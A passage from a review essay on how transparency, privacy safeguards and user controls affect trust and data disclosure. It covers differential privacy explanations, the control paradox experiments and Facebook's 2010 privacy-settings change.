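A smaller prototype study asked about trust rather than comfort. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, a chatbot with a panel that shows its current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Nineteen people used it to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. Ten linked their trust to the accuracy of these estimates, and participants reported trusting the chatbot more when the estimates were correct.

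Participants lost trust when the panel exposed stereotyping. One woman got better answers after she set her gender to male. A man who had asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives received an eight-day one when he lowered his socioeconomic status in the panel. This loss of trust was reasonable, since the chatbot gave people worse answers based on its estimates of who they were. The gain in trust is harder to justify, because a correct guess about someone's age may be a reason to expect more suitable advice, but it is not evidence that the company will look after their data. Five people were also uncomfortable seeing the estimates at all, and seven worried about privacy.

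Many assistants now keep notes on their users between conversations, which gives researchers another way to test whether visibility helps. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 pilot study by Yan, Fischer and Clos in which hidden memory lowered users' opinion of a chatbot and visible memory raised it. This resembles Verenkotte and Spann's finding about silence. When a chatbot mentions a quarrel from last month, it has already revealed that it keeps records, so showing users the rest may ease their fears.

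Being able to see the notes does not give users control over them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analysed real ChatGPT records and concluded that the system has more influence than the user over what enters its memory. OpenAI also describes a newer version of the feature that continually updates a broad summary of the user instead of keeping separate items, as the older one did. A summary may be easier to read, but it could make it harder for users to find a sentence they want removed.

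People sometimes learn how an assistant uses their data from what it does. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust*, a 2025 experiment with AI agents, people least trusted an agent that used personal data without regard to their privacy preferences. Compared with that agent, estimated trust was 0.97 higher for one that did not personalise and 0.88 higher for one that personalised but respected those preferences. People were also more willing to use the agent that respected their preferences than the one that ignored them. This supports the view that people react to how a system uses their data and do not object to every use.

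It is less clear whether seeing what an assistant has stored about them changes what people tell it next. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 14 people reviewed the memories that ChatGPT had saved about them. Some said they might share more selectively afterwards, while others welcomed the memories as long as they led to useful personalisation. Participants tended to prefer that ChatGPT remember their projects rather than their personal lives. The study was small and relied on what people said they might do. A stronger test would be to show half of an assistant's users what it has stored about them, then compare what the two groups disclose over the following month.

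## Experiments that explain privacy safeguards

ChatGPT users who review their saved memories can see what OpenAI keeps about them, but not how well it protects those records. A company can try to reassure people about this by describing its privacy-enhancing technologies, which extract useful information from personal data while limiting what anyone can learn about a particular person. These technologies are harder to explain than the reason for an advertisement, because hardly anyone can check how a company protected the record of a click on a film, even though people can usually remember whether they clicked.

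### Randomised response and differential privacy

One such method, randomised response, needs only a coin. Suppose a sleep app wants to know how many of its users take sleeping pills. Each user tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes on heads and no on tails, regardless of the truth.

If 30 per cent of users take pills, the half who answer truthfully produce yeses from 15 per cent of all users. The half who answer at random produce another 25 per cent, so about 40 per cent say yes. The company knows how many yeses come from the coins, so it can subtract them and double what is left:

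(40% − 25%) × 2 = 30%

Each answer is deniable, because anyone who said yes may have tossed tails and then heads. A yes still raises the chance that a user takes pills from 30 to about 56 per cent. Of 1,000 users, about 400 say yes, and 225 of those take pills.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on this kind of leak. Changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. In the example, pill-takers say yes 75 per cent of the time and everyone else 25 per cent, so the multiplier is 3 and ε is about 1.1. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) suggests explaining the guarantee to participants as a change in odds. A yes triples the odds that the user takes pills, from 3:7 to 9:7.

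*We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of what experts want in a privacy label, notes that a smaller epsilon gives more privacy but less useful data. Even in this example, the coins roughly double the margin of error. With 1,000 users, it is about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 if everyone told the truth.

The protection also depends on who adds the randomness. In the local model, people or their devices add it before sending anything, so a hacker who breaks into the organisation finds only scrambled answers. In the central model, the organisation collects the true answers and adds randomness to the statistics it publishes, so a hacker could find all the true answers.

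### Descriptions that raise expectations but not sharing

*I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) examined how people react to differential privacy in two surveys with 2,424 American participants. Participants imagined that a friend had asked for their salary for a pay-transparency project, or that their doctor had asked them to share medical records with a research non-profit.

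In the first survey, people read direct statements of how likely various leaks were. Among those who cared about hacking, the odds of agreeing to share were about three times as high when they read that there was no risk of hacking as when they read that the risk was greater than that of someone breaking into their bank account. For example, if half would share at the higher risk, about three-quarters would share at no risk.

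The second survey described differential privacy instead. The researchers collected 76 descriptions from companies, news outlets and academic work, and wrote or selected six typical ones. One called it "the gold standard in data privacy and protection", another mentioned statistical noise, and a third promised "almost no risk". Each description made people more confident that at least one kind of leak would not happen. None reliably changed their willingness to share, although privacy assurances have reduced disclosure in some other experiments. The estimates are too imprecise to tell whether the most favourable description more than doubled the odds of sharing or left them unchanged.

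Much of the added confidence was misplaced. People who read "almost no risk" had 2.6 times the odds of thinking that hackers could not learn their salary or medical history. That belief is correct under the local model but wrong in a typical central system, and the description did not specify which one the organisation used. Overall, participants were right about fewer than half of the possible leaks under the local model and about half under the central one.

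Cummings and colleagues think sharing did not rise because the descriptions often didn't address what people cared about. Someone worried about the project passing on their salary details gains little from learning that a data analyst can't see them. Their explanation is plausible, since no single kind of leak concerned much more than 60 per cent of people. But the first survey also stated the risk outright, while people in the second had to work it out from phrases such as "statistical noise".

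Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020) got a more encouraging result in an earlier study, *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*. They asked people to share health-related information with an app. Participants who read that differential privacy would protect their information shared more of it, especially sensitive items such as substance use. They struggled most to understand how the technique alters data. Descriptions of its practical implications improved understanding and increased sharing, even though one description warned that personal information might leak if someone broke into the company's database.

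Understanding and sharing rose together in that study. But the researchers tested participants' understanding before asking about sharing, showed the description again to those who failed, and excluded anyone who failed twice. The results therefore describe people who had passed a test, which few users of a real app will do. People who pass may also differ from those who fail in how carefully they read or how readily they believe a company, so the study does not show that understanding caused the extra sharing.

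### Putting a number on the risk

None of the six descriptions told people how strong the protection was, although differential privacy with a very large epsilon protects almost nothing. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara et al., 2023) addresses how to explain epsilon. One approach is to translate it into a risk. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that such explanations can be effective, depending partly on the audience's technical background.

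In *Communicating the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth (2024) tried this with 378 people. To help improve city infrastructure, participants could donate records of their journeys with a fictitious car-sharing service. The risk was that someone could correctly guess that a donor had visited a particular place. With an epsilon of 0.1, donating would raise this risk from 20 to at most 22 per cent.

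A preliminary study used a starting risk of 50 per cent, which donating would raise to 53. Some participants were alarmed by the 53 per cent and overlooked that they faced nearly all of that risk whether or not they donated. The main study therefore used a lower starting risk. It compared five screens. One mentioned differential privacy without giving the risk, and the other four gave the risk in text alone, with sliders, with a grid of 100 dots, or with both sliders and dots.

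Between 63 and 72 per cent of people chose to donate, depending on which screen they saw, but the differences were not reliable. Franzen and colleagues conclude that telling people about the risk does not necessarily discourage them from donating. But only 71 to 82 people saw each screen, so the study could easily have missed a drop of 10 percentage points.

People's average estimates of the risk after donating were between 48 and 53 per cent on every screen, more than twice the correct figure. Participants who were good with numbers did better with the sliders alone, but not reliably with the combined version.

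One advantage of the combined screen was that people's decisions matched their privacy concerns. According to the statistical model, almost everyone with little concern would donate, compared with about 36 per cent of the most concerned. The other screens showed no reliable relationship between concern and donation. Franzen and colleagues treat this match as the mark of an informed decision, and informed decisions are a better aim than simply collecting more data. But people who saw the combined screen put the risk at 48 per cent on average, so some of the most concerned may have refused because they greatly overestimated the danger. Everyone also had the same level of protection, so the study can't show whether people would have noticed a weak guarantee and turned it down.

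Franzen and colleagues also describe a 2017 experiment in which Bullek and colleagues used a coloured spinner to explain randomised response. People could correctly rank different levels of protection, but disliked having to "lie" when the spinner chose their answer. They objected because they understood that the answers were random, so better understanding does not guarantee greater acceptance.

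### Guarantees and audits for health data

Companies can promise a result, such as deleting the data after a year, instead of explaining the mathematics. *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data* (Wang, De Viti and colleagues, 2026) tested promises of this kind on 494 Americans. Participants imagined donating their medical records to help develop a treatment for a common disease. The researchers randomly varied whether a for-profit or non-profit body was asking and whether it offered one of four guarantees. They then asked participants what protection they expected.

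| Guarantee | Expected it of a for-profit body, without and with the promise | Expected it of a non-profit body, without and with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Removing details that identify the donor | 26% and 68% | 52% and 67% |
| Limiting access to authorised scientists | 37% and 58% | 43% and 42% |
| Deleting or locking the data after a set time | 37% and 67% | 57% and 100% |
| Using the data only for the stated treatment | 37% and 74% | 76% and 84% |

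Without a promise, people expected considerably more of non-profits than of for-profit bodies, but a promise brought expectations of for-profit bodies close to those of non-profits for most of the guarantees. Each percentage comes from only about 20 people, so a typical figure could be off by 20 points or more, but the overall pattern is clear.

Willingness to donate changed much less. Across the published for-profit groups, 64 per cent of people who read any promise were willing to donate, compared with 58 per cent of those who read none. For non-profits, the figures were 73 and 71 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that the promises did not directly affect willingness. However, their statistical model held expectations constant, so this finding excludes any effect that came from raising them. The for-profit comparison group had only 19 people, so the results are consistent with a real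 increase or even a decrease.

People who expected an organisation to use their data only for the stated purpose were much more willing to donate it. Wang and colleagues infer that promises raise expectations and that expectations raise willingness. Random assignment supports the first claim, but the evidence for the second is only a correlation.

Some participants also read one of two statements about audits of the technology. In one, a board of outside experts appointed by the organisation would audit it regularly and publish the results. In the other, anyone could audit it, including experts the donor trusted. Participants noticed these statements and expected the audits, but were no more likely to expect the organisation to keep its promise.

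Wang and colleagues found that an audit affected people's willingness to donate their data only when a for-profit body promised to use it only for the stated treatment. In that case, 10 of 19 people would donate without an audit and 28 of 39 with one. This difference could be due to chance, especially as slightly fewer people expected the organisation to keep the promise when it came with an audit.

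Participants had some good reasons for doubt. One pointed out that the organisation had appointed its own "external" board. Another wrote, "They can guarantee privacy all they want; things still get hacked." Nobody saw the results of an audit, so they had only a further promise to back up the promise of privacy. Showing people a published report, with either good or bad findings, would be a better test of whether audits affect trust.

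Wang and colleagues warn that, because promises raised expectations so easily, a for-profit organisation could engage in "privacy washing", using vague or exaggerated claims to make people expect more protection than they will get. Their example is GoodRx, which promised never to share personal health information but passed sensitive data to advertisers. Non-profits, however, are credited with safeguards they have never promised, and there was a public outcry when a mental health helpline run by a non-profit shared its data with a commercial company.

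### A safeguard that does not exist

*The Importance of Being Earnest* (Agahari, Dirksen and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a safeguard has to be real to reassure people. In November 2021, the researchers asked 1,457 people in the UK to imagine selling data about their driving through an online marketplace. In one version, the marketplace could see all the data but gave buyers only aggregate statistics. In another, it used multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their own data to each other. In the third, it used "Data Computation Protection", which the researchers had made up.

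| Average rating (1 to 5) | Marketplace sees the data | Multi-party computation | Fictitious technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control | 2.99 | 3.51 | 3.55 |
| Privacy concern | 3.28 | 2.95 | 2.98 |
| Trust in the marketplace | 3.37 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Trust in data buyers | 2.96 | 3.16 | 3.12 |
| Willingness to share | 2.83 | 3.08 | 3.02 |

The real technology raised willingness to share by about 0.23 standard deviations and the fictitious one by about 0.18. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.1 points in favour of the fictitious technology to 0.2 points in favour of the real one. A study this large would probably have detected a large advantage for the real technology.

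This does not show that people respond to any technical name, because the fictitious technology had its own description, written in much the same terms as the real one. Reviewers objected that the study never paired the same description with different names. Agahari and colleagues attribute the effect to the general description. The comparison version also told people that the marketplace could see everything, so some may have been reacting sensibly to a better information flow.

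### What produced the trust

An invented technology produced the effect equally well, so knowledge of how the real one works can't explain it. Most likely, people believed what the description promised. They don't need to understand cryptography to see the benefit of a marketplace that can't read their data, much as patients don't need to understand chemistry to want a drug that works. But based on the argument by Felzmann and colleagues, the promise may draw on existing trust more than it creates new trust.

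The other studies give this some support. People expected more of non-profits before reading any promise, and some who trusted for-profit bodies said the law or fear for their reputation would keep those bodies honest. Franzen and colleagues report that in the study by Xiong and colleagues, trust in the organisation collecting the data mattered more than the details of differential privacy.

Technical language may also reassure people regardless of what it promises. In the survey by Cummings and colleagues, the "gold standard" description nearly doubled the odds that people thought their data was safe from hackers, though it did not explain how the technique worked. In the marketplace study, people also trusted the buyers more, although neither technology would make a buyer more honest. An experiment could test this by describing the same technology with either a strong promise or an obviously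 weak one. If both descriptions increased sharing equally, the content of the promise would be very unlikely to be the reason.

In the study by Agahari and colleagues, people became more willing to share their data even though their trust in the marketplace did not reliably rise. They may have thought the technology left the marketplace with less power to harm them. A safeguard can replace some of the trust that sharing would otherwise require, but only if it exists, and the participants could not check whether it did.

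Agahari and colleagues therefore want companies to promise specific properties, such as that only the sender and recipient can read a message, and want independent bodies to test whether the promises are true. Such tests could be worthwhile even if telling people about them does little to increase trust. An auditor could have caught GoodRx sending health data to advertisers whether or not users knew about the audit.

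## Laboratory experiments on user control

A privacy setting protects only people who use it well, whereas an outside audit can protect even those who never hear of it. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein argued that settings can even leave people worse off. Their three experiments with students at a North American university are the source of the control paradox. The researchers recorded which personal questions people answered, not just which ones they said they would answer, which gives the experiments an advantage over many of the studies of explanation.

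### A coin toss over publication

In the first experiment, 132 students filled in a questionnaire for what they believed was a new campus networking site. Its 40 optional questions would form a profile that only the university community could see. One group of 67 students read that the site would publish their profiles, while the other 65 read that it would publish a random half of the profiles. Random selection gave the second group less control over publication, but it also halved the chance that anyone would see their answers. If students cared only about exposure, the second group should have answered more questions than the first.

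On average, students answered fewer of the intrusive questions when publication depended on chance (61.5 per cent) than when it was certain (80.8 per cent). The 95 per cent interval for this gap, calculated from the published test, runs from about 10 to 28 percentage points, so random variation between small groups is unlikely to explain it.

An earlier version of the paper, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein's 2010 draft of *Misplaced Confidences*, reports response rates of 89 and 87 per cent across all the questions, so the coin toss hardly affected ordinary questions. Of the seven questions that a separate group of students had rated most intrusive, four were about cheating on a partner or in coursework, and three asked for an email address, home address and phone number. When publication was certain, 63 per cent of students gave a phone number, compared with 31 per cent when it was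 not.

One statistic in the 2013 article is wrong. The article reports F(1, 130) = 7.71 with a p-value below .001 for the effect of the coin toss across all questions, but an F of 7.71 corresponds to a p-value of about .006. If the coin toss had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur only about 0.6% of the time.

It is less clear that the students were reacting to a loss of control. Under both rules, students could prevent the site from showing their phone number by not entering it. The coin toss took away only their ability to ensure that the site would show it, which is an unusual form of privacy control.

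The coin toss also halved the benefit of answering. That alone should not matter, because it halved the risk as well, but some costs stayed the same. Suppose that a student values having a phone number on the site at €3, would pay €1.60 to avoid the nuisance calls it might bring, and dislikes giving it to the researchers by €0.80. The value of answering is then

certain publication: 3 − 1.60 − 0.80 = €0.60

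coin toss: 1.50 − 0.80 − 0.80 = −€0.10

This student gives the number when publication is certain and withholds it when it is not, without making any mistake about control.

Brandimarte and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. If students had simply lost interest in a site that might not show their profile, they should have put less effort into time-consuming questions, such as which courses they were taking, but the number of words they wrote did not differ reliably between the groups. Both groups also skipped intrusive questions more often than harmless ones, which suggests that they were protecting sensitive information. These results count against boredom as an explanation, but they do not address the €0.80. Students may be less willing to give a stranger their phone number than a harmless list of courses, even though the phone number is quicker to type.

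The students may also have disliked uncertainty itself. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports an online experiment in which uncertainty about risk drove people's decisions about disclosure. Participants could earn a small reward for sharing personal information. Some had to decide at once, while others could wait until they had learned more, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *New study challenges assumptions about our attitudes to data privacy online*. Uncertainty is therefore a plausible alternative to control as an explanation for the students' reluctance, but it is unproven because they knew the odds of their coin toss, whereas people online seldom know the odds of misuse.

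The 2010 draft includes another experiment, which the published article leaves out. It avoided the problem of halved benefits by keeping publication certain for all 61 students, and it varied who was responsible for publication. Students answered 84 per cent of the questions when the site would create their profile automatically and 71 per cent when a researcher would do it. The difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .08), and Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledged that students might have answered fewer questions because they distrusted the researcher.

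### A wider audience

In the second published experiment, 200 students answered a shorter version of the questionnaire. The researchers again varied whether publication was certain. They also varied whether the site was visible only to students or also to faculty, which would be riskier for a student who had cheated in an exam.

When a coin toss decided whether answers would be published, students answered fewer intrusive questions if faculty could see the site. The audience made much less difference when publication was certain. Brandimarte and colleagues concluded that students who felt in control of publication paid less attention to who would read their answers.

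The second misprint in the article affects this result. The effect of the audience when publication was certain is reported as t(98) = 0.864, p = .052, and described as barely significant, but a t of 0.864 corresponds to a p of about .39, which is not significant. If the t-value is right, these students showed no reliable reaction to faculty, which makes the case for distraction slightly stronger, whereas the printed p-value would mean they did react somewhat. The claim depends on whether the audience mattered more under the coin toss than under certain publication, and that difference was significant, but not by much (F = 4.12, p of about .04).

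The students' reported worries support the control paradox more clearly. They were more concerned about privacy when there was a 50% chance that other students would see their profile than when both students and faculty were certain to see it. The calculation in my €3 student example cannot explain this, because halving the chance of exposure is no reason to worry more.

The effect on concern was also very large, about two standard deviations, which is nearly three times the largest effect in the Top-Fit experiments. A difference that large after one sentence of instructions is a good reason to repeat the experiment.

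### Permission boxes

The third experiment is the closest to the settings on a real website. Students answered ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, and read that the researchers meant to publish the anonymous answers in a research bulletin. The 134 students received one of four forms. On one form, answering a question automatically gave permission to publish the answer. The others had boxes to tick, and the researchers would publish nothing unless the student ticked them. The 2010 draft gives the fullest results:

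| How students gave permission | Students | Questions answered | What they released | Privacy concern (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By answering | 33 | 60.6% | Every answer they gave | 5.70 |
| One box for all answers | 32 | 84.4% | All 32 ticked the box | 4.87 |
| One box for all answers, and boxes for gender, age and country of birth | 33 | 83.3% | All 33 ticked every box | 3.88 |
| A box for each question | 36 | 96.1% | 10 released everything, 10 nothing and 16 some answers | 3.58 |

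The single box produced the most striking result. It let students answer the researchers' questions and still refuse publication, but they all agreed to publication and then answered about 24 percentage points more of the questions than students without a box. *Secrets and Likes* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, 2020), a later review, describes this as people sharing more because they have control that they rarely exercise.

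The result for boxes on individual questions is weaker evidence than it first appears. Students with these boxes answered nearly everything, but 10 of the 36 released none of their answers. The group therefore published at most 72 per cent, only about 12 points more than the students without boxes. When the draft counts an unreleased answer as no answer, the two groups do not differ significantly (p = .53).

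The published article is hard to reconcile with this. It describes its measure as answers that students both gave and agreed to publish, and it estimates that a box for each question raised disclosure by 36 percentage points. That matches the rise in answers given to the researchers, from 60.6 to 96.1 per cent, but it is three times the largest possible rise in released answers. According to a note in the article, both measures gave similar results. The group sizes and levels of concern match those in the draft, so different participants are unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

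If the draft is right, students given individual boxes told the researchers more and kept some of it out of the bulletin, which is roughly what privacy advocates would want. Some may have left the boxes empty only to save effort, though. In another group, which the draft describes in full, the researchers would publish each answer unless the student ticked a box to stop them. Of those 35 students, 19 let everything be published and none withheld everything. The default therefore considerably affected what students released, although both groups had the same choice.

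Brandimarte and colleagues also argue that control made students ignore the danger of being identified. Students who agreed to publish their gender, age and country of birth answered about as many sensitive questions as those whose details would stay private. But the research they cite on identifying people from personal details used full dates of birth and postcodes. Age and country of birth do little to identify a 22-year-old born in the United States, though they might identify the only student from Iceland. The experiment also had no group whose details would be published without a permission box, so it can't show whether control made students ignore this risk or whether they never saw one.

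### Why control over release might distract people

Brandimarte and colleagues suggest three reasons for the paradox. People deciding whether to release information may not consider the consequences. Their attention is also limited, so focusing on a prominent choice about publication leaves less attention for what readers might do with the answers. And people tend to overestimate the importance of their own actions compared with other people's. They may therefore give too much weight to control over release, even though their protection depends on control over use once the information is out.

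The article compares this with seat belts. It cites research suggesting that belts save fewer lives than expected from their design, because people who wear them drive more recklessly, and that they have increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. This is risk compensation, which economists also call the Peltzman effect. The comparison is imperfect because a seat belt still works in a crash, while a permission box gives no protection once the student has ticked it. Brandimarte and colleagues' other example is closer. People feel safer driving than flying because they are at the wheel, so they pay less attention to the other drivers, whom they can't control.

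The experiments support this account only in part. In the permission-box experiment, the researchers estimated how much of the extra disclosure remained after they adjusted for privacy concern. The estimate fell from 25 to 22 percentage points for the single box, from 36 to 30 for the individual boxes, and from 24 to 18 for the form with personal details. Reduced concern therefore accounts for about an eighth to a quarter of the effect. One possible reason for the rest is that people who have already ticked a box feel committed to giving an answer.

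None of the experiments varied control over use, so none directly tested whether control over release distracts people from it. Researchers could test this with a sleep app by giving some users a choice about whether to answer a question on depression, and separately telling some users that the app would never use the answer for anything else. If the theory is right, that promise should matter less to users who have the choice. Research on what people do after handing over data is also scarce. Kumar (2026), in *Navigating a Changing Privacy Landscape*, notes that most earlier studies concern first-time disclosure, and compares requests to provide data with requests to keep or delete it.

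Research outside privacy casts doubt on one version of the mechanism. The 2010 draft compared students with gamblers who bet more because they feel in control. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested that idea in 17 experiments with 10,825 people, who chose or received lottery numbers, colours on a roulette wheel or chocolates. Having a choice rarely made people expect a better result unless it improved their chances. In one lottery, people rated their likelihood of winning at 5.49 out of 9 if they had picked their own numbers and 5.45 if the computer had picked them. When choosers were more optimistic, it was because some already believed certain options were luckier and chose those.

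These results are consistent with the control paradox. A student with a permission box can actually stop publication, whereas a lottery player who picks a number gains no power over the draw. The paradox requires only that people with real control pay less attention to other risks. But the results do mean that researchers can't assume every choice will make people feel safe, even one that gives them no real control.

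The theory also needs to specify how people react to losing control. In the coin-toss experiments, participants with less control worried more and disclosed less. But Acquisti and colleagues also discuss "digital resignation", in which people feel so powerless over their data that they stop trying to protect it. Both reactions are possible, perhaps because a student can skip a question more easily than an internet user can avoid every tracker. Unless researchers specify in advance which reaction they expect, almost any result could count as support for the theory.

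### Whether the paradox has been repeated

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the three experiments. *Misplaced Confidences* mentions one similar study with consistent results, in which the wider audience was a neighbouring university, but the same researchers ran it. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) treats the control paradox as an established human pattern and tests whether language models simulating people show it too. A simulation that reproduced the pattern would not confirm it, since the model's training data may include accounts of the original experiments. Masur and Ranzini's reversal of another well-known privacy finding is a reason to repeat the experiments with real people.

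*Order of Control and Perceived Control over Personal Information* (Shulman, Ngo and Meyer, 2020) reviewed 16 related papers on perceived control and disclosure. The studies are difficult to combine because some treated control as a cause and others as a result, many designs were not comparable, and some papers did not report effect sizes. One of the 16, a 2014 field study by Keith and colleagues, provides some evidence against the paradox. Participants in a mobile game started with a setting that shared their information with all players, and they were more likely to make it stricter when the controls were easier to use.

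The starting points may explain the difference. The students with permission boxes began with nothing published, so they could use the boxes only to release more. The players began with everything shared, so their controls were mainly useful for sharing less. If so, whether control raises or lowers disclosure depends on what is shared if people do nothing.

Shulman and colleagues also distinguish data by how directly they reveal a fact about someone. The students gave out complete facts, such as whether they had cheated. A calendar app collects appointments that may together reveal a diagnosis, and a location tracker collects raw data from which a company could infer the appointments. The researchers expect people to feel less in control the more inference it takes to get from the data to the fact. The students could see exactly what each answer revealed, but sleep-app users who permit movement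 tracking can't, so the students' results may not apply to them.

### Assurances, informality and misdirection

Many features of a form, including a permission box, can change what people disclose. John and colleagues (2011) asked students whether they had done things such as reading someone else's email or driving while drunk. As Acquisti and colleagues describe the study, some students saw an official-looking university website that promised anonymity and confidentiality, and others saw an obviously amateur one. Independent raters thought the official site was much more secure, but students were considerably more likely to admit to such behaviour on the amateur site.

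The likely reason is that the assurances reminded students that there was something to be careful about. This fits the theory that explanations can lower trust by bringing a risk to mind, and it helps explain why an honest promise may fail to increase sharing. In another experiment in the same review, drawing attention to privacy policies reduced disclosure whether the policies were protective or intrusive. In both cases, people seem to have reacted more to the subject of privacy than to the level of protection. But the two websites in John and colleagues' study differed in appearance as well as in their promises, so a casual design may itself have encouraged less guarded answers.

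People also judge assurances by comparison. Acquisti and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Adjerid and colleagues in which people answered two sets of sensitive questions, each after an assurance of either high or low protection. Those who received high assurances both times disclosed about as much as those who received low ones both times. In the second round, people whose protection had improved disclosed much more than people whose protection had fallen. Participants seem to have had little idea how much protection was enough, but they noticed a change. A company could exploit this by starting with poor protection and announcing an improvement, even if its final policy were no better than a competitor's.

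Adjerid and colleagues (2013) found that simple misdirections, which drew people's attention elsewhere without changing the risk, could weaken the effect of a privacy notice on disclosure. *Gone in 15 seconds* (2013), an article by some of the same researchers, warns that even simpler notices and more usable controls may not improve people's decisions.

These results make it more plausible that a permission box could distract people, since much weaker distractions seem to work. They also suggest limits to what a notice can achieve. A sleep app may explain its data use clearly on one screen and ask about depression three screens later, after questions about caffeine and a cheerful animation. By then, a user who understood the explanation may no longer be thinking about it.

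### Asking more than once

Letting users decide what to release also lets companies ask again. An app can accept a blank answer today and send a reminder next week, so users must refuse every time to keep the information private. In *Tell me more, tell me more*, Fleming, Edwards and colleagues (2023) tested whether people who first decline to answer do so when asked a second time.

The researchers first asked 27 people 67 personal questions, from their height to their sexual fantasies. A few days later, in a laboratory, participants decided how many of their answers to sell for publication on a website for two weeks. Each extra item improved their chance of winning £5. The items became steadily more intrusive, and participants could stop at any point. They then made the same decision for another two weeks of publication, with another chance to win £5. On average they sold 38.7 items the first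 time and 43.0 the second. No answers were published, but all the participants had believed they would be.

In an online study, 132 students chose twice how many items of personal data to sell in imaginary sales. The average rose from 25.3 items to 27.8, but 104 of the students gave the same answer both times. Eighteen sold more the second time, by an average of 24 items, and ten sold less, by an average of 10. A second request therefore seems to have no effect on most people and a large effect on a few. Privacy concern did not fall, even though average disclosure rose.

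Fleming and colleagues connect this to the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. However, the two requests here were identical, and neither study had a group that faced only the later request. Participants may have sold more because they had got used to the task. In the laboratory, some may also have reasoned that information already public for two weeks would do little further harm in another two.

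The laboratory study also included a small test of control. Before the second decision, half the participants learned that the researchers would replace their first decision with one a stranger had made for them. This loss of control did not reliably change what they sold next. With about 13 people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect, so the result is very weak evidence against the control paradox.

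### Controls that do nothing

If feeling in control is enough to change people's behaviour, a company might create that feeling without giving people any real control. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. People often blamed themselves when the feed did not do what they expected.

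*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect than the 2018 study. In the experiment, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had no setting, some had a slider that selected posts by popularity, and some had an identical slider that only shuffled the posts. The placebo slider in the 2018 study had raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, while Hsu and colleagues estimated the benefit of a slider at 0.13 points. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, which copied more features of the original study, also found a small effect.

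One reason is that most people ignored the slider. Only 28 per cent of those with the placebo version used it, and having an unused slider did not noticeably help. Among people who used it, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8 to 12 per cent, and satisfaction rose slightly as a result. People chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the statistical adjustments missed.

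König's warning that user satisfaction does not prove a setting works therefore still applies, but a fake setting probably won't please many people. Neither study measured trust or disclosure. A fake slider for posts also carries little risk, whereas a privacy setting that fails can expose someone. Hsu and colleagues cite Facebook's "Friends Only" setting, which was supposed to restrict users' data to their friends, although Facebook still shared it with outside apps that those friends used. Facebook settled the case for $5 billion.

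### Adjusting what an algorithm produces

The popularity slider also tested control over output, since the working version changed what people saw. People who used either the working slider or the placebo felt slightly more in control, and the estimate for the working one was, if anything, a little lower. A minute may be too short for people to discover whether a setting works, especially when they don't know what the feed would have looked like without it.

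People can easily judge how much control they have over a forecast, because they can see the number and change it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a small amount. This is some of the best-known evidence for the idea that control makes algorithms acceptable. But using a forecast, trusting the organisation behind it and giving that organisation personal data are three different things. Someone may use an adjustable algorithm without trusting it, because they can correct its mistakes.

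Adjusting an algorithm can also require users to disclose more information. The parent who wants the sleep app to ignore three bad weeks could delete that data, but has to tell the company about their newborn to get advice that suits the household.

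## Field evidence on user control and data sharing

*Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls* (Tucker, 2014) analyses an advertising experiment during which Facebook changed its privacy settings for millions of people at once. In the spring of 2010, a US charity that pays for girls' schooling in East Africa was testing advertisements on the site. It targeted graduates of 20 liberal arts colleges and fans of 19 celebrities, most of them known for supporting girls' education or similar causes.

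The charity showed each group two versions of its appeal at random. The personalised version named the reader's college or favourite celebrity. For the other version, the charity used the same data to choose the audience but did not mention the college or celebrity. A third, untargeted advertisement could go to any American adult on Facebook. The campaign reached 1.2 million users and drew 1,995 clicks.

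On 26 May, about halfway through the test, Facebook unveiled simpler privacy settings. Users had previously faced 50 settings with more than 170 options. Now they could choose who saw their posts with a single control, keep more of their profile private, and block outside apps from their information with one click. None of this changed how advertisers could target or personalise their messages. The charity had planned its test without knowing about the change.

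Tucker's 2010 working paper gives the estimated chance that someone who saw an advertisement clicked on it:

| Advertisement | Before the new settings | After |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted and personalised | 0.18% | 0.35% |
| Targeted, with generic wording | 0.24% | 0.25% |
| Untargeted | 0.03% | 0.06% |

Personalised advertisements did worse than generic ones before the change and better afterwards. Both versions went to the same groups, so the generic version's results indicate how much interest in the charity would have changed anyway. Subtracting the generic version's rise of 0.01 percentage points from the personalised version's 0.17 leaves about 0.16 points that the new settings might explain. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

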